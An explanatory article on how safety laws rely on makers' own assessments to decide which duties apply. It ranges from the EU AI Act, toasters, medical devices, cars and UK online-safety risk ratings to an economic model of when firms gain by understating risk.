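# Self-assessment by developers as a trigger for safety obligations in AI and other product regimes

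## What does it mean for a developer's own assessment to trigger a duty?

A self-assessment is a maker's judgement of how risky its own product is, what it can do, or whether it meets the rules. Many safety laws use that judgement as a trigger, meaning that it decides which duties apply. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a company that sells recruitment software may conclude that its program does only minor clerical work and so is not a "high-risk AI system", the class that carries the Act's main product-safety duties. Most of the duties then do not apply to the company or to the employers who use its software.

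Small differences in what a tool does can decide whether it counts as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a tool that only writes job descriptions from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications is not high-risk. A similar tool is high-risk if it chooses the qualifications itself, or if it goes on to compare CVs with the description and recommend candidates. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, a note from the law firm Skadden, expect the draft to influence regulators although it does not strictly bind them. The duties for recruitment software and the Act's other listed uses start on 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. From then on, the company's own view will decide in practice whether its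 product is treated as high-risk, until an authority looks into the case.

In ordinary EU product law, too, the CE mark on toys, machines and radio equipment is in effect the manufacturer's own declaration that the product meets the essential legal requirements (European Commission, *Evaluation of the New Legislative Framework*, 2022). Similarly, companies that train the most capable AI models judge, under safety rules they wrote themselves, whether a new model has reached a level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards.

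### What the maker has to judge

A maker may face three separate questions: whether the law covers its product (scope), which risk class or threshold applies to it (class), and whether it meets the requirements of that class (compliance).

All three arise for the recruitment company. The AI Act applies to providers that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so the company must first decide whether its program is an AI system. This is uncertain often enough that the Commission has published separate guidelines on it. The company must then decide whether the program is high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview names CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. Only a company that places its product in that class has to ask whether it complies, for instance whether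 people can properly oversee the system.

Some mistakes on these questions reduce oversight more than others. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses an electric coffee pot as an example, which also works here. A hypothetical law on household electrical appliances might let makers test simple appliances themselves but require an outside laboratory to test anything with a pressurised boiler before it goes on sale.

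Suppose the maker gets scope and class right but compliance wrong. It tests the pot against a standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but leaves out the heating element, the gap Carnahan and Phelps describe. The pot may well be dangerous. But the maker has signed a declaration and kept a test report that lists the standard, so an inspector who reads the report can see that nobody tested the heating element. If the pot has a pressurised boiler, the laboratory has also had a chance to notice.

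A mistake about class does more damage to the system of checks. If the maker wrongly treats the boiler as unpressurised, the laboratory never receives a pot, so it cannot check the boiler, the heating element or anything else it would have examined. A mistake about scope does even more damage. A maker that wrongly decides its pot is catering equipment, and so outside the law, runs none of the required tests, keeps no report and signs no declaration. An authority reviewing the declarations for household appliances would not find the pot.

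This ranks mistakes by how few later chances anyone has to find them, and it is a poor guide to harm. A misclassified pot may be perfectly safe, while a correctly classified one with a bad heating element can burn down a kitchen.

A developer's own assessment does not usually settle whether a duty legally applies. Under the AI Act, national authorities may re-examine a classification and order the provider to comply, and they may fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. In such a case, the duties applied all along, but the provider was not performing them. So a self-assessment "triggers" a duty mostly in the practical sense that it determines whether the company acts as if the duty exists.

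Some judgements about a product's class are also harder to contest than others. Anyone with a gauge can measure the pressure in a boiler, but many AI rules depend on the product's intended purpose, which the provider defines. An example is the AI Act's notion of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI built into a regulated product is high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that a component has a safety function where its purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. It excludes components meant solely for purposes such as user assistance or convenience. An outsider who doubts the stated purpose has to argue from how the company sells the product and what the product does.

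### Who assesses, and when

The usual vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from the two main international standards bodies. The person or organisation that provides the product carries out a first-party assessment. Someone with an interest in using the product, such as a buyer, carries out a second-party assessment. Someone independent of the provider, with no user interest in the product, carries out a third-party assessment. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the first party is usually the supplier, the second is usually the customer, and the third is a body independent of both.

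Under ISO/IEC's definitions, an assessment by an outside consultant still counts as first-party if the maker hires the consultant and controls the work. By that test, outside experts who examine an AI company's model under the company's direction are doing first-party work. ISO/IEC also classes regulators that protect consumers as second parties, because it sees them as representing users. Few people outside the standards world use the terms this way, and for most purposes the distinction that matters is between the maker and everyone else.

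In this vocabulary, independence is freedom from another organisation's control or authority, while impartiality is objectivity about the outcome, which ISO/IEC explains as freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest. A laboratory that depends on fees from the manufacturers whose products it tests can be independent of each of them and still have a reason to please them.

Testing a product is also separate from signing the declaration that it conforms. ANSI's *U.S. Conformity Assessment System* lists the supplier's declaration of conformity as a first-party method, and suppliers commonly base it on their own testing. But ANSI notes elsewhere that some US regulations require third-party testing before a supplier may sign. A self-declaration of conformity is therefore a statement that the maker signs without outside certification, though a third party may have done some or all of the testing.

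Under EU law, manufacturers are responsible for "conformity assessment", the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. Depending on the product's risks, a law may also require the involvement of a notified body, an organisation that a member state chooses for the task on criteria that include competence and impartiality. The European Commission describes this involvement as an addition to the manufacturer's responsibility, so a manufacturer that uses a notified body still answers for its product.

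Under the AI Act, a provider must judge its system's intended use before putting it on the market. A self-assessed scheme has no outside check at that stage, so the first person outside the company to examine the judgement, if anyone does, will normally do so once customers have the product. Checks after sale, which EU law calls market surveillance, can get a bad product corrected or withdrawn, but only a check before sale can keep it from reaching anyone.

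### Declarations that the regulator receives and declarations in a drawer

A regulator can review a maker's assessment only if it knows about it, so it matters whether the maker has to report it. Some laws require the maker to file the assessment with an authority or enter it in a register, while others require only that the maker write it down and produce it on request.

The AI Act requires both registration and documentation from providers that exempt a listed system from the high-risk class. The provider must register the system in an EU database, which gives authorities notice of its conclusion. It must also document its assessment before sale, but according to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, it hands over this document only when a national authority asks. Under the draft guidelines, the document should state the system's purpose, why the system falls under a listed use, which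 ground for exemption applies and why, and why the system does not profile people. When lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, they reduced the information required in the database entry but kept the entry itself as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

When developers file their declarations, the authority has a list from which it can draw a sample. It can also compare competitors that sell similar products and ask why one claims an exemption that the others do not. Customers can use the list too, and the European Commission encourages organisations buying AI systems to look up exemptions in the database. If developers do not file their declarations, the authority must first learn that a product exists, then suspect a problem, then ask for the declaration. Filing does not guarantee scrutiny, since a regulator may never read what it receives.

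A company that decides its software is not an AI system, or that it serves none of the listed uses, has no exemption to register, and Article 6 does not require it to record its reasons. The errors that remove the most oversight can therefore also be the least documented.

### Why legislators rely on the maker

The maker knows the product best because it chose the design, ran the early tests and saw the versions that failed. An outside assessor has to learn this, largely from the maker, which takes time. The maker's advantage is largest when the product is new and few people elsewhere understand it.

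Capacity for outside assessment is also scarce. In the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the European Parliament and Council said compliance had become more burdensome than expected partly because technical standards and national conformity assessment arrangements were late. For 18 months from 27 July 2026, the amendment lets notified bodies already approved under certain other product laws assess high-risk AI in the products those laws cover, under certain conditions. The standards have been even slower to arrive. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, European Parliament Research reports. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. The delay is a problem for self-assessment too, because without a finished standard a maker has no agreed criteria to assess itself against.

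The law often does not require outside assessment of the AI models that underlie many different products. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. The sample excludes the United States and China. The survey found no binding duty outside the EU for model developers to evaluate their models. Almost every public evaluation body in the sample lacked the power to act on its findings.

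Requiring outside approval also causes delay, and a queue at the laboratory holds up safe products along with dangerous ones. Governments also consider their own costs. *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) passes on NIST's advice that US agencies coordinate their checks with those of the private sector, to reduce unnecessary burden and make better use of federal resources. This advice supports using private assessors of any kind, including commercial laboratories, and self-assessment is the cheapest form. Legislators commonly accept these arguments for low-risk products and reject them as the risk rises. ANSI likewise lists a high risk from non-compliance among the circumstances in which third-party testing may be appropriate.

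A longstanding objection to self-assessment is that the maker has a stake in the result. If it finds its product to be low-risk, it avoids tests and paperwork and saves time. Carnahan and Phelps hold that the quality of any assessment depends on the assessor's competence, consistency and impartiality. They warn that badly conducted assessments may lead to "widespread dishonesty" and to harm to health, safety or the environment. By their criteria, the maker is often the most competent assessor available, but it is seldom the most impartial.

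Defenders reply that the maker also has a reason to classify its product accurately, because it can face fines, lawsuits and a damaged reputation if the product turns out to be worse than declared. Which incentive is stronger depends on how much a low classification saves, how likely anyone is to discover the error and how severe the consequences would be, all of which vary considerably from one law to another.

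The objection holds even when developers act in good faith. An engineer who has spent two years on a product and must choose between two defensible readings of a vague rule may sincerely choose the convenient one. Penalties for deliberate evasion will do little to prevent this kind of error. A second reader might catch it, but only if they see the file.

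## How do product laws turn a manufacturer's declaration into obligations?

The manufacturer of an electric toaster sold in the European Union keeps the product's technical file. No authority approves the toaster before it reaches the shops, and no outside laboratory has to test it. But by signing a declaration, the manufacturer becomes answerable for the product for years afterwards. Companies and officials commonly use the European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022) to interpret the rules. *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), a summary from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, describes the guide as not legally binding but key to understanding the rules.

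### One toaster, from design to inspection

A toaster that runs on 230 volts falls under the Low Voltage Directive, which applies to equipment using between 50 and 1,000 volts of alternating current. Other directives cover electromagnetic interference and hazardous substances. The maker has little to judge at this stage, since anyone can check the voltage.

The Directive sets broad safety objectives, which EU product law generally calls essential requirements. For instance, users must not get electric shocks, and the appliance must not reach dangerous temperatures. The European Commission credits this technique, the "New Approach", with keeping product law short, flexible and neutral between technologies. But a toaster must get hot enough to brown bread, so its engineers need more exact instructions.

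Harmonised standards supply the exact figures. The European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and the one for toasters, EN 60335-2-9, adds to a general standard for household appliances. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a toaster that meets the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show that it does not. A maker may depart from the standard, and might have to if its toaster has an unusual heating element. The toaster then loses the presumption, and the maker must explain in its own file how the design meets the safety objectives.

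EU law has a set of conformity assessment procedures, or "modules", lettered A to H. For products such as toasters, the Low Voltage Directive offers only Module A, internal production control, which involves no notified body. In the text that nlfnorm.cz's *Module A* reproduces, the manufacturer acts "under its sole responsibility". It first compiles a technical file that covers the product's design, manufacture and operation and includes an adequate analysis of the risks. It must also control production so that every unit matches the file, because a good prototype proves little about later units. Finally, it signs the EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on each unit. The same procedure can apply to very different products. *Conformity assessment Module A*, from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, applies it to drones.

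The toaster's declaration is a short document that identifies the product and its manufacturer, lists the laws and standards the manufacturer relied on, and carries a signature. The manufacturer has a duty to make a safe toaster with or without the declaration. The signed declaration gives inspectors a named company that has accepted responsibility and a list of specific claims to check against the product. The manufacturer must keep the declaration and the file for ten years. If either is missing, authorities can act against the manufacturer even when the toaster is safe.

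Many toasters come from factories outside the EU, where its inspectors have no powers. Under *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020*, these toasters may be sold in the EU only if a business there, such as an importer or a warehouse company, takes on certain tasks. The business must verify that the declaration and the technical file exist, keep the declaration ready for the authorities, and put its name and address on the product, the packaging or an accompanying document. It does not have to test the toaster or judge whether the file is correct.

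National market surveillance authorities examine documents and, where appropriate, test samples in a laboratory. The Regulation requires them to choose their targets by risk, taking into account likely hazards, the company's past record, and complaints or media reports. Inspectors may buy samples without revealing who they are. If a toaster fails, the authority can make the company correct it, withdraw it from shops or recall it from customers, and national law sets the fines. Authorities in other member states then presume that the toaster is non-compliant, unless they conclude otherwise from their own investigation.

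Because makers do not file their declarations, an authority usually learns of a dangerous toaster from customs officers, a competitor or an injured customer.

### When a notified body has to look

Adding Wi-Fi to the toaster brings it under the Radio Equipment Directive. The maker may still assess ordinary electrical safety itself. But for the toaster's use of radio spectrum and, since August 2025, for the cybersecurity of internet-connected equipment, the maker may self-assess under Module A only if it has fully applied harmonised standards that the Commission has listed. Otherwise a notified body has to examine the design or the maker's quality system.

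When the Commission listed the cybersecurity standards in January 2025, it specified that they give no presumption of conformity to equipment that lets the user choose not to have a password. A toaster that lets its owner skip the password must therefore be assessed by a notified body. This trigger is unusually clear because an inspector can check it by switching the toaster on.

For medical devices, the trigger is a risk class. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 has four classes and an annex with 22 rules for assigning devices to them, based on features such as how long the device stays in the body, whether it has a power source and what it is for. Wheelchairs are in class I, hearing aids in class IIa, lung ventilators in class IIb and pacemakers in class III.

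The maker of an ordinary class I medical device assesses it alone but must register the device and its class in an EU database. If the device is sterile, measures something or is a reusable surgical instrument, a notified body examines only those aspects. For class IIa and above, a notified body normally audits the manufacturer's quality system and reviews technical files. It reviews a sample of files for class IIa and most class IIb devices, and every file for class III. It then issues a certificate, and the manufacturer still signs the declaration.

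The manufacturer of a medical device first applies the classification rules itself. If several rules fit the device, the strictest one governs. If the notified body disagrees with the manufacturer about the class, the national authority decides. This procedure can resolve a disagreement over class IIa or IIb, but it doesn't catch a device that the manufacturer has wrongly put in class I, because that device never goes to an outside assessor. An authority may still notice the mistake in the database or hear of it from a competitor.

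The class of software can depend on how the maker describes it. Under rule 11 of the Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least in class IIa, and it is in class III if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. Most other medical software is in class I. For example, an app that only stores a patient's symptom diary may be in class I or not be a medical device at all. If the app also suggests the likely illness to a doctor, a notified body has to examine it.

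The law determines a medical app's intended purpose from the manufacturer's labels, instructions and advertising, so the company cannot disown a claim in its sales brochure. But a carefully worded brochure may keep a capable app in class I until someone looks at how doctors use it.

### Cars in America and in Europe

The United States relies on self-declaration even for products as dangerous as cars. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, carmakers certify that each vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which include performance requirements for brakes, airbags and lights. The carmaker attaches a permanent label stating that the car conforms to the standards in force on its date of manufacture. It may then sell the car without government approval of its safety.

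The Act forbids a maker to certify a car if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is materially false or misleading. The maker can check that the car complies by running the government's crash test or by using simulation and engineering analysis, but the car must pass if the government runs the test. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys new cars and pays laboratories to test some of them.

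American carmakers partly determine which safety standards apply to their vehicles, because they set each vehicle's gross weight rating, which is its maximum loaded weight. Several standards, including those on electronic stability control and roof strength, apply only to vehicles rated at 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg) or less. A maker could in principle avoid these standards by rating a vehicle above the limit, but it would then have to pay for tyres that can carry the higher weight and brakes that can stop it.

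After sale, the duty to recall depends on a further self-assessment. A manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must report it to NHTSA within five working days, notify owners and repair the vehicles free of charge. The same applies if it decides that a vehicle does not meet a standard. In *United States v. General Motors* (1983), a federal court held that the duty also arises when the manufacturer should have reached that conclusion, so a company cannot put off the duty by not deciding.

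NHTSA, too, can investigate and order a recall without waiting for the carmaker. Carmakers regularly send it figures on deaths, injuries and complaints. It can order a recall for a safety defect even if the car meets every standard, which matters for new technology that no standard yet covers.

In the EU, a carmaker needs approval before it can sell a car. Under Regulation (EU) 2018/858, it submits a vehicle type, meaning a model with defined technical features, to the approval authority of one member state. A technical service, usually a testing organisation that the authority has designated, tests sample vehicles or witnesses the manufacturer's tests. The authority also checks that the factory can keep building cars that match the sample. Its approval is then valid throughout the EU. The manufacturer issues a certificate of conformity with every car. This is still a self-declaration, but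 it is narrower than the American label because the manufacturer declares only that the car matches an approved type.

Each system also has elements of the other. American carmakers need an emissions certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency before they can sell their cars. Since September 2020, each EU member state has had to test at least one vehicle on the market for every 40,000 new vehicles registered there the previous year. The Commission can fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle.

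European approval also has a weakness, because officials see a sample vehicle that may differ from the cars people drive.

### Online services that rate their own risks

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023, enforced by the communications regulator Ofcom, applies self-assessment to services. Social media sites, search engines and other services covered by the Act must assess the risk that people in the UK will encounter illegal content there. Services that children are likely to use must also assess harms to children, as Ofcom's *Enforcement programme to monitor if services are meeting their children’s risk assessment* describes. Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* explains when an assessment meets the legal standard of "suitable and sufficient". A provider rates each kind of illegal content separately, as high, medium, low or negligible risk.

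The Act requires a service to take proportionate safety measures, and what is proportionate depends partly on the findings of its risk assessment. Ofcom's codes of practice recommend measures according to a service's size and risk ratings, and a provider that adopts the recommended measures counts as complying. Under the codes that Ofcom published in December 2024, a service with a medium or high rating for at least two kinds of illegal content is "multi-risk" and should, for example, set performance targets for content moderation and train its moderators. A small service that rates itself low for every kind of illegal content can skip those measures.

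The codes also recommended that file-sharing services at high risk of hosting child sexual abuse images compare uploads with known images. The file-sharing service Pixeldrain had not taken appropriate measures against such material when Ofcom looked into it. After Ofcom intervened, Pixeldrain reassessed its risk and introduced image matching, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom updates enforcement programme on CSAM risks in file-sharing services*. Ofcom has since announced stronger rules on this material in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026).

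Snapchat's ratings took longer to settle. Ofcom requested the app's risk assessment under its *Enforcement Programme to monitor compliance with the illegal content risk assessment duties* (2025). Snap, the app's owner, appeared not to have rated every kind of illegal content, and Ofcom doubted that the ratings it gave reflected how likely the content was to appear. Snap revised the assessment, but Ofcom was still not satisfied. Facing possible enforcement, Snap's senior managers promised a full review. The company then reassessed all its ratings and submitted a new version on 1 December 2025.

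Ofcom's *Snap Inc's compliance assurances* (2026) describes "significant and meaningful change" in the new version of Snap's assessment. Ofcom closed the case in January 2026 without deciding whether the assessment complied with the Act. In *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026), Ofcom said that the improved assessment will require Snapchat to have a broad range of safety measures. If the new ratings are right, some of those measures were probably already due while the old ratings were in place.

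Snapchat's assessment was one of 104 that Ofcom collected in the first year, and Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) reports "notable issues" in how providers had carried them out. *New Year New Risk Assessment*, a summary of the findings by the law firm Katten, is more mixed. It reports that many records were of high quality and most identified the risk factors that Ofcom expected, but few providers used those factors thoroughly. Many, for instance, did not properly examine how encrypted messaging might raise the risk of certain offences. There was little evidence that safety controls worked, and 69 of the 104 records named nobody as responsible for the assessment. Ofcom asked 11 providers to revisit their records and five to reconsider their ratings.

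These figures do not show how many ratings were wrong. Ofcom's teams read more than 10,000 pages of the providers' own reasoning, which is better evidence of whether a rating was supported than of whether it was accurate. The sample also came from services with large audiences or high risks. Katten mentions an estimate that the Act covers 100,000 services, which would mean Ofcom collected assessments from fewer than one in a thousand.

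The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, takes a much harsher view in *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025). It points out that no platform rated itself high-risk for content on suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders. Only one of 69 assessments of illegal content rated the risk of suicide offences as high, and one major platform rated its risk as low for every harm it analysed. The foundation argues that Ofcom has tacitly endorsed the other platforms' ratings by asking only five to reconsider theirs.

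The foundation's best evidence is research in which more than a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen such content on six of the largest sites in the previous week. This is hard to reconcile with low ratings for suicide and self-harm material at the vast majority of platforms, though it does not show which platform's rating is wrong. The foundation also reports that over 95% of the posts recommended to a 15-year-old's account on Instagram and TikTok were harmful. This is weaker evidence about children in general, because recommendations depend heavily on what an account has already viewed.

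Ofcom now expects more evidence for favourable ratings. It wants robust reasons for a "low" rating and accepts "negligible" only where evidence shows that the harm is impossible or extremely unlikely, as the law firm Wiggin explains in *What can we learn*. A provider must justify treating a lack of data as a lack of harm. Where the evidence is inconclusive, Katten adds, the provider should choose the higher rating. Providers must also consider unintended uses of their services, whereas a medical device's class depends on the purpose its maker intends. Ofcom's examples of good practice include a video games company that rated its risk of illegal hate speech as high despite its moderation, because of its size and the number of reports about voice chat.

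In April 2026, Ofcom demanded more than 70 second-year assessments, covering 43 services, by the end of July. It also expected that some of the most widely used services would have to publish summaries later in the year, which would let outsiders compare the ratings.

Providers must also update their assessments before any significant change to a service. On 6 October, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks of Instagram Instants, a feature for sharing disappearing photos, before launching it in May (The News International, *UK regulator probes Meta over child safety risks*, 2026). Meta says that the feature has safeguards, such as blocked screenshots, and that it briefed Ofcom beforehand (Free Press Journal, *Meta's Instagram Instant Feature Under Investigation For Risk Checks*). Because the law requires an adequate assessment in its own right,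 Meta could be in breach even if the feature proved harmless.

A provider that breaches the duties to keep records and review its compliance faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, under Ofcom's *Record Keeping and Review Guidance* (2024). Oliver Griffiths, Ofcom's head of online safety, writes in *Online Safety Act* (2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee, that recovering payments from overseas sites with no UK assets is "particularly challenging". He suggests letting Ofcom seek court orders to block a service or cut off its UK income solely because it has not paid.

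### The regimes compared

The table covers the usual procedure in each regime and leaves out special cases.

| Regime | Who sets the class | Who checks | When | What the regulator sees | After a wrong declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU toaster (Module A) | The law, by voltage | The maker; authorities check a selection | Maker before sale, authorities after | The declaration and file, if it asks | Correction, withdrawal or recall; national fines |
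| EU medical device, class I | The maker, under the classification rules | The maker; authorities check a selection | Maker before sale, authorities after | A database entry with the class; the file, if it asks | Correction or recall; a notified body must examine the device if its true class is higher |
| EU medical device, classes IIa to III | The maker, subject to the notified body's review; the authority settles disputes | A notified body, then authorities | Before sale and periodically after | A database entry and certificate; the file, if it asks | Loss of the certificate; correction or recall |
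| US vehicle safety | The maker, by stating vehicle type and weight rating | The maker; NHTSA tests a selection | Maker before sale, NHTSA after | Reports of defects, injuries and complaints; test data, if it asks | Recall with free repair; civil penalties |
| EU vehicle type approval | The law, mainly by use, seats and mass; the authority confirms | A technical service and the approval authority | Before sale, then during production and on the market | The application and test reports | Loss of approval; recall; fines |
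| UK online services | The provider, by rating its own risks | The provider; Ofcom reads a selection | Provider yearly and before significant changes, Ofcom after | The assessments it requests | Revised assessment, investigation or fine |

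## When does a firm gain by understating its own risk?

A firm that puts its product in a lower class avoids the duties of the higher one, and pays for this only if someone finds out. A simple model compares the two sides. Let C be the extra cost of declaring the higher class, such as testing, paperwork and a notified body's fees. Let q be the probability that an authority catches a firm that has under-classified its product, and let F be everything the firm then loses, including the cost of complying late. Under-classification costs qF on average, so on money alone the firm declares truthfully when

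C ≤ qF.

Suppose C is 400,000 euros and F is 15 million euros. The firm breaks even when q is C/F, or about 2.7%. If q is 1%, understating the risk saves 400,000 euros and costs 150,000 euros on average, so the firm's expected gain is 250,000 euros. About 99 in 100 firms that do this keep the full 400,000 euros.

The inequality adapts a result from Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). In their model, people who commit harmful acts can report themselves to an authority and pay a fixed sanction, or stay silent and risk a larger one. They report when the fixed sanction is no more than the larger one multiplied by the probability of an examination.

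In the basic model, people know what they did and care only about the average cost, and examiners never make mistakes. Kaplow and Shavell later allow for examiners who miss violations, which lowers q. If inspectors examine 4% of products and recognise a wrong class half the time, q is 2%, and the firm in the example still gains by hiding.

### What raises the stakes

C is often much larger than the assessor's bill. If the stricter procedure delays a launch by three months, the firm also loses three months of profit and perhaps some customers to a faster rival. F can also exceed the fine. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, count civil liability and consumer dissatisfaction among the penalties for breaking environmental rules. But a firm cannot lose more than it has, so a small company may go bankrupt long before it has paid the full fine.

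The table varies the illustrative figures.

| Case | C (euros) | F (euros) | q needed for a truthful declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 400,000 | 15 million | 2.7% |
| Delay costs another 300,000 | 700,000 | 15 million | 4.7% |
| Lawsuits and lost customers add 10 million | 400,000 | 25 million | 1.6% |
| The firm has only 2 million to lose | 400,000 | 2 million | 20% |

The last row also describes overseas websites that Ofcom can fine but from which it struggles to collect.

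Bad publicity may raise F less than regulators hope. Johnson (2014) studied press releases about safety violations and found signs that the named workplaces complied better afterwards, but the sample was small and most of the estimates were not statistically significant.

Publicity can also raise q by prompting employees elsewhere to speak up. The US workplace safety regulator used a cutoff to decide when to issue press releases, so it was close to chance whether violators near the cutoff received one. Heese and Leonelli (2025) used this rule in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* and found that after a press release, whistleblower tips rose by about 15% at nearby facilities in the same industry. The extra tips led to more inspections, more detected violations and fewer injuries. But in the example, even a full 15% increase would raise q only from 1% to 1.15%.

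Adding duties to the higher class raises C, which gives more firms a reason to avoid that class. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, recounts a similar argument by the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser. As a standard becomes stricter, the firms that comply perform better, but more firms risk the penalty instead of complying. Beyond some point, a stricter standard can make overall performance worse.

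### Whom the inspectors visit

So far we have treated q as fixed, but the firm's declaration can change it. Inspectors have good reasons to concentrate on products declared high-risk, which are likely to do more harm and come with more documents to check. If they do, a firm that declares the lower class also reduces its chance of inspection.

In Kaplow and Shavell's best scheme, the authority does the reverse. It examines people who report no harmful act most often, and those who report the worst acts not at all, because they have nothing worse to hide. The examination rate for each report is

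p = (R − r) / (S − r),

where r is the sanction attached to that report, R is the highest sanction that anyone pays for a truthful report, and S is the maximum penalty. Suppose that there are three product classes, which cost a firm nothing, 200,000 euros and 400,000 euros, and that the maximum penalty is 15 million euros. The authority should then examine 2.7% of products declared in the lowest class, 1.4% of those in the middle class and none in the highest.

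Product regulators cannot follow this advice exactly. In the model, someone who reports the worst act pays and has no further obligations. A manufacturer that correctly declares a pacemaker to be in the highest class has only accepted a set of duties and may still build a bad pacemaker, so the authority needs to inspect firms that declare the highest class as well as those that don't.

An authority that can make 100 inspections a year might face 500 products declared high-risk and 9,500 declared low-risk. If it spends 90 inspections on the high-risk group, it can inspect about one in 950 of the low-risk products. At that rate, F would have to be 380 million euros to make the firm in the example declare truthfully. Even if the authority spent all 100 inspections on the low-risk group, q would be about 1%. Raising q to 2.7% would take roughly 250 random inspections of that group. Complaints,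 tips and a searchable register improve these odds because they let inspectors pick suspicious products instead of drawing at random.

### What companies confess

American environmental law offers a test of when firms report against their own interest. Since 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy has reduced fines for companies that disclose and correct violations they find themselves. A company that finds a violation through systematic self-auditing, discloses it within 21 days and meets several other conditions can avoid the punitive part of the fine, but it still owes the part that takes away any profit from the violation.

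Pfaff and Sanchirico compared violations disclosed under the policy from 1994 to 1999 with those in the agency's ordinary enforcement cases. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-disclosed violations but only 17.0% of the others. The self-disclosed violations also carried smaller fines, even before the reduction. In one case, the telephone company GTE accounted for 511 violations by failing to notify authorities of batteries containing sulphuric acid.

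This pattern fits the inequality, since a missing form is cheap to fix and a leaking plant may not be. But the policy excludes violations that caused or might cause serious harm, so the disclosed violations would be skewed towards minor ones even if every firm were honest. The data also cannot show how many serious violations companies knew about but did not disclose.

Leniency alone does not persuade many firms to disclose violations. Toffel's (2008) results in *Coerced Confessions* suggest that regulators must put substantial resources into enforcement to get firms to disclose under the Audit Policy. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of facilities that voluntarily disclosed violations. This is roughly what Kaplow and Shavell recommend, provided that firms disclosing minor violations are not hiding major ones.

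### Honest mistakes and convenient ones

The inequality describes strategic under-classification, in which a firm knows the right class but chooses a lower one. Many wrong declarations have other causes. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a firm that doesn't know a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, also describe firms that object to a law on principle and firms with poor management systems. They point out that a trucking company gains nothing when its drivers use the wrong side of the road, so incompetence usually explains the offence.

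They also note that executives regularly obey laws even when the chance of punishment is so low that obedience makes no economic sense. A q of 1% therefore does not mean that every firm cheats.

Motivated optimism, in which people sincerely believe the reading of a rule that suits them, lies between calculation and honest error. To include doubt in the model, let m be the firm's own estimate of the chance that its product belongs in the higher class. The firm then declares the higher class when C ≤ mqF. With C and F as before and q at 5%, qF is 750,000 euros. A firm that puts m at 60% expects to lose 450,000 euros by choosing the lower class, so it declares the higher one. If its engineers put m at 40%, the expected loss falls to 300,000 euros and the lower class looks cheaper. A modest change in how the engineers read the rule therefore reverses the firm's choice, though they may never do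 this calculation.

Doubling F to 30 million euros would make the firm at 40% declare the higher class. It would hardly affect a firm that has misread the rule and puts m at 1%, because this firm expects to lose only 15,000 euros. Clearer rules or official advice would help it more. An outside assessor might also notice the mistake, although one paid by the firm has its own incentives.

Penalties can even discourage a firm from investigating itself. Pfaff and Sanchirico explain that an internal investigation creates files that opponents can demand in court and gives employees information they may share with the regulator. A firm that suspects bad news may therefore decide not to investigate. One remedy they proposed in earlier work is to lower the fine to the extent that the regulator relied on the firm's own audit to detect the violation.

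### Regulating the assessment itself

Regulators can also set rules for how a firm reaches its judgement. Under what Braithwaite calls "enforced self-regulation", each company writes safety rules for its own circumstances, and a public agency approves them or sends them back. The company must set up an independent compliance group to inspect its work. The agency audits that group and can punish breaches of the company's own rules.

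The proposal assumes that companies are better able than the state to inspect themselves, but not necessarily more willing. At the Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, Braithwaite found that three inspectors from headquarters usually came unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit.

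Braithwaite would deal with unwillingness by making the head of compliance criminally liable for failing to report that management had overruled the compliance group. This raises q because someone who knows the facts must report them, and that person faces a penalty for silence even when silence would benefit the company. He predicts that a few prosecutions would be enough to make most compliance directors report. He concedes that company lawyers would study the rules more closely than any official, and that managers could still punish a troublesome compliance group by giving it poor offices and refusing its travel requests.

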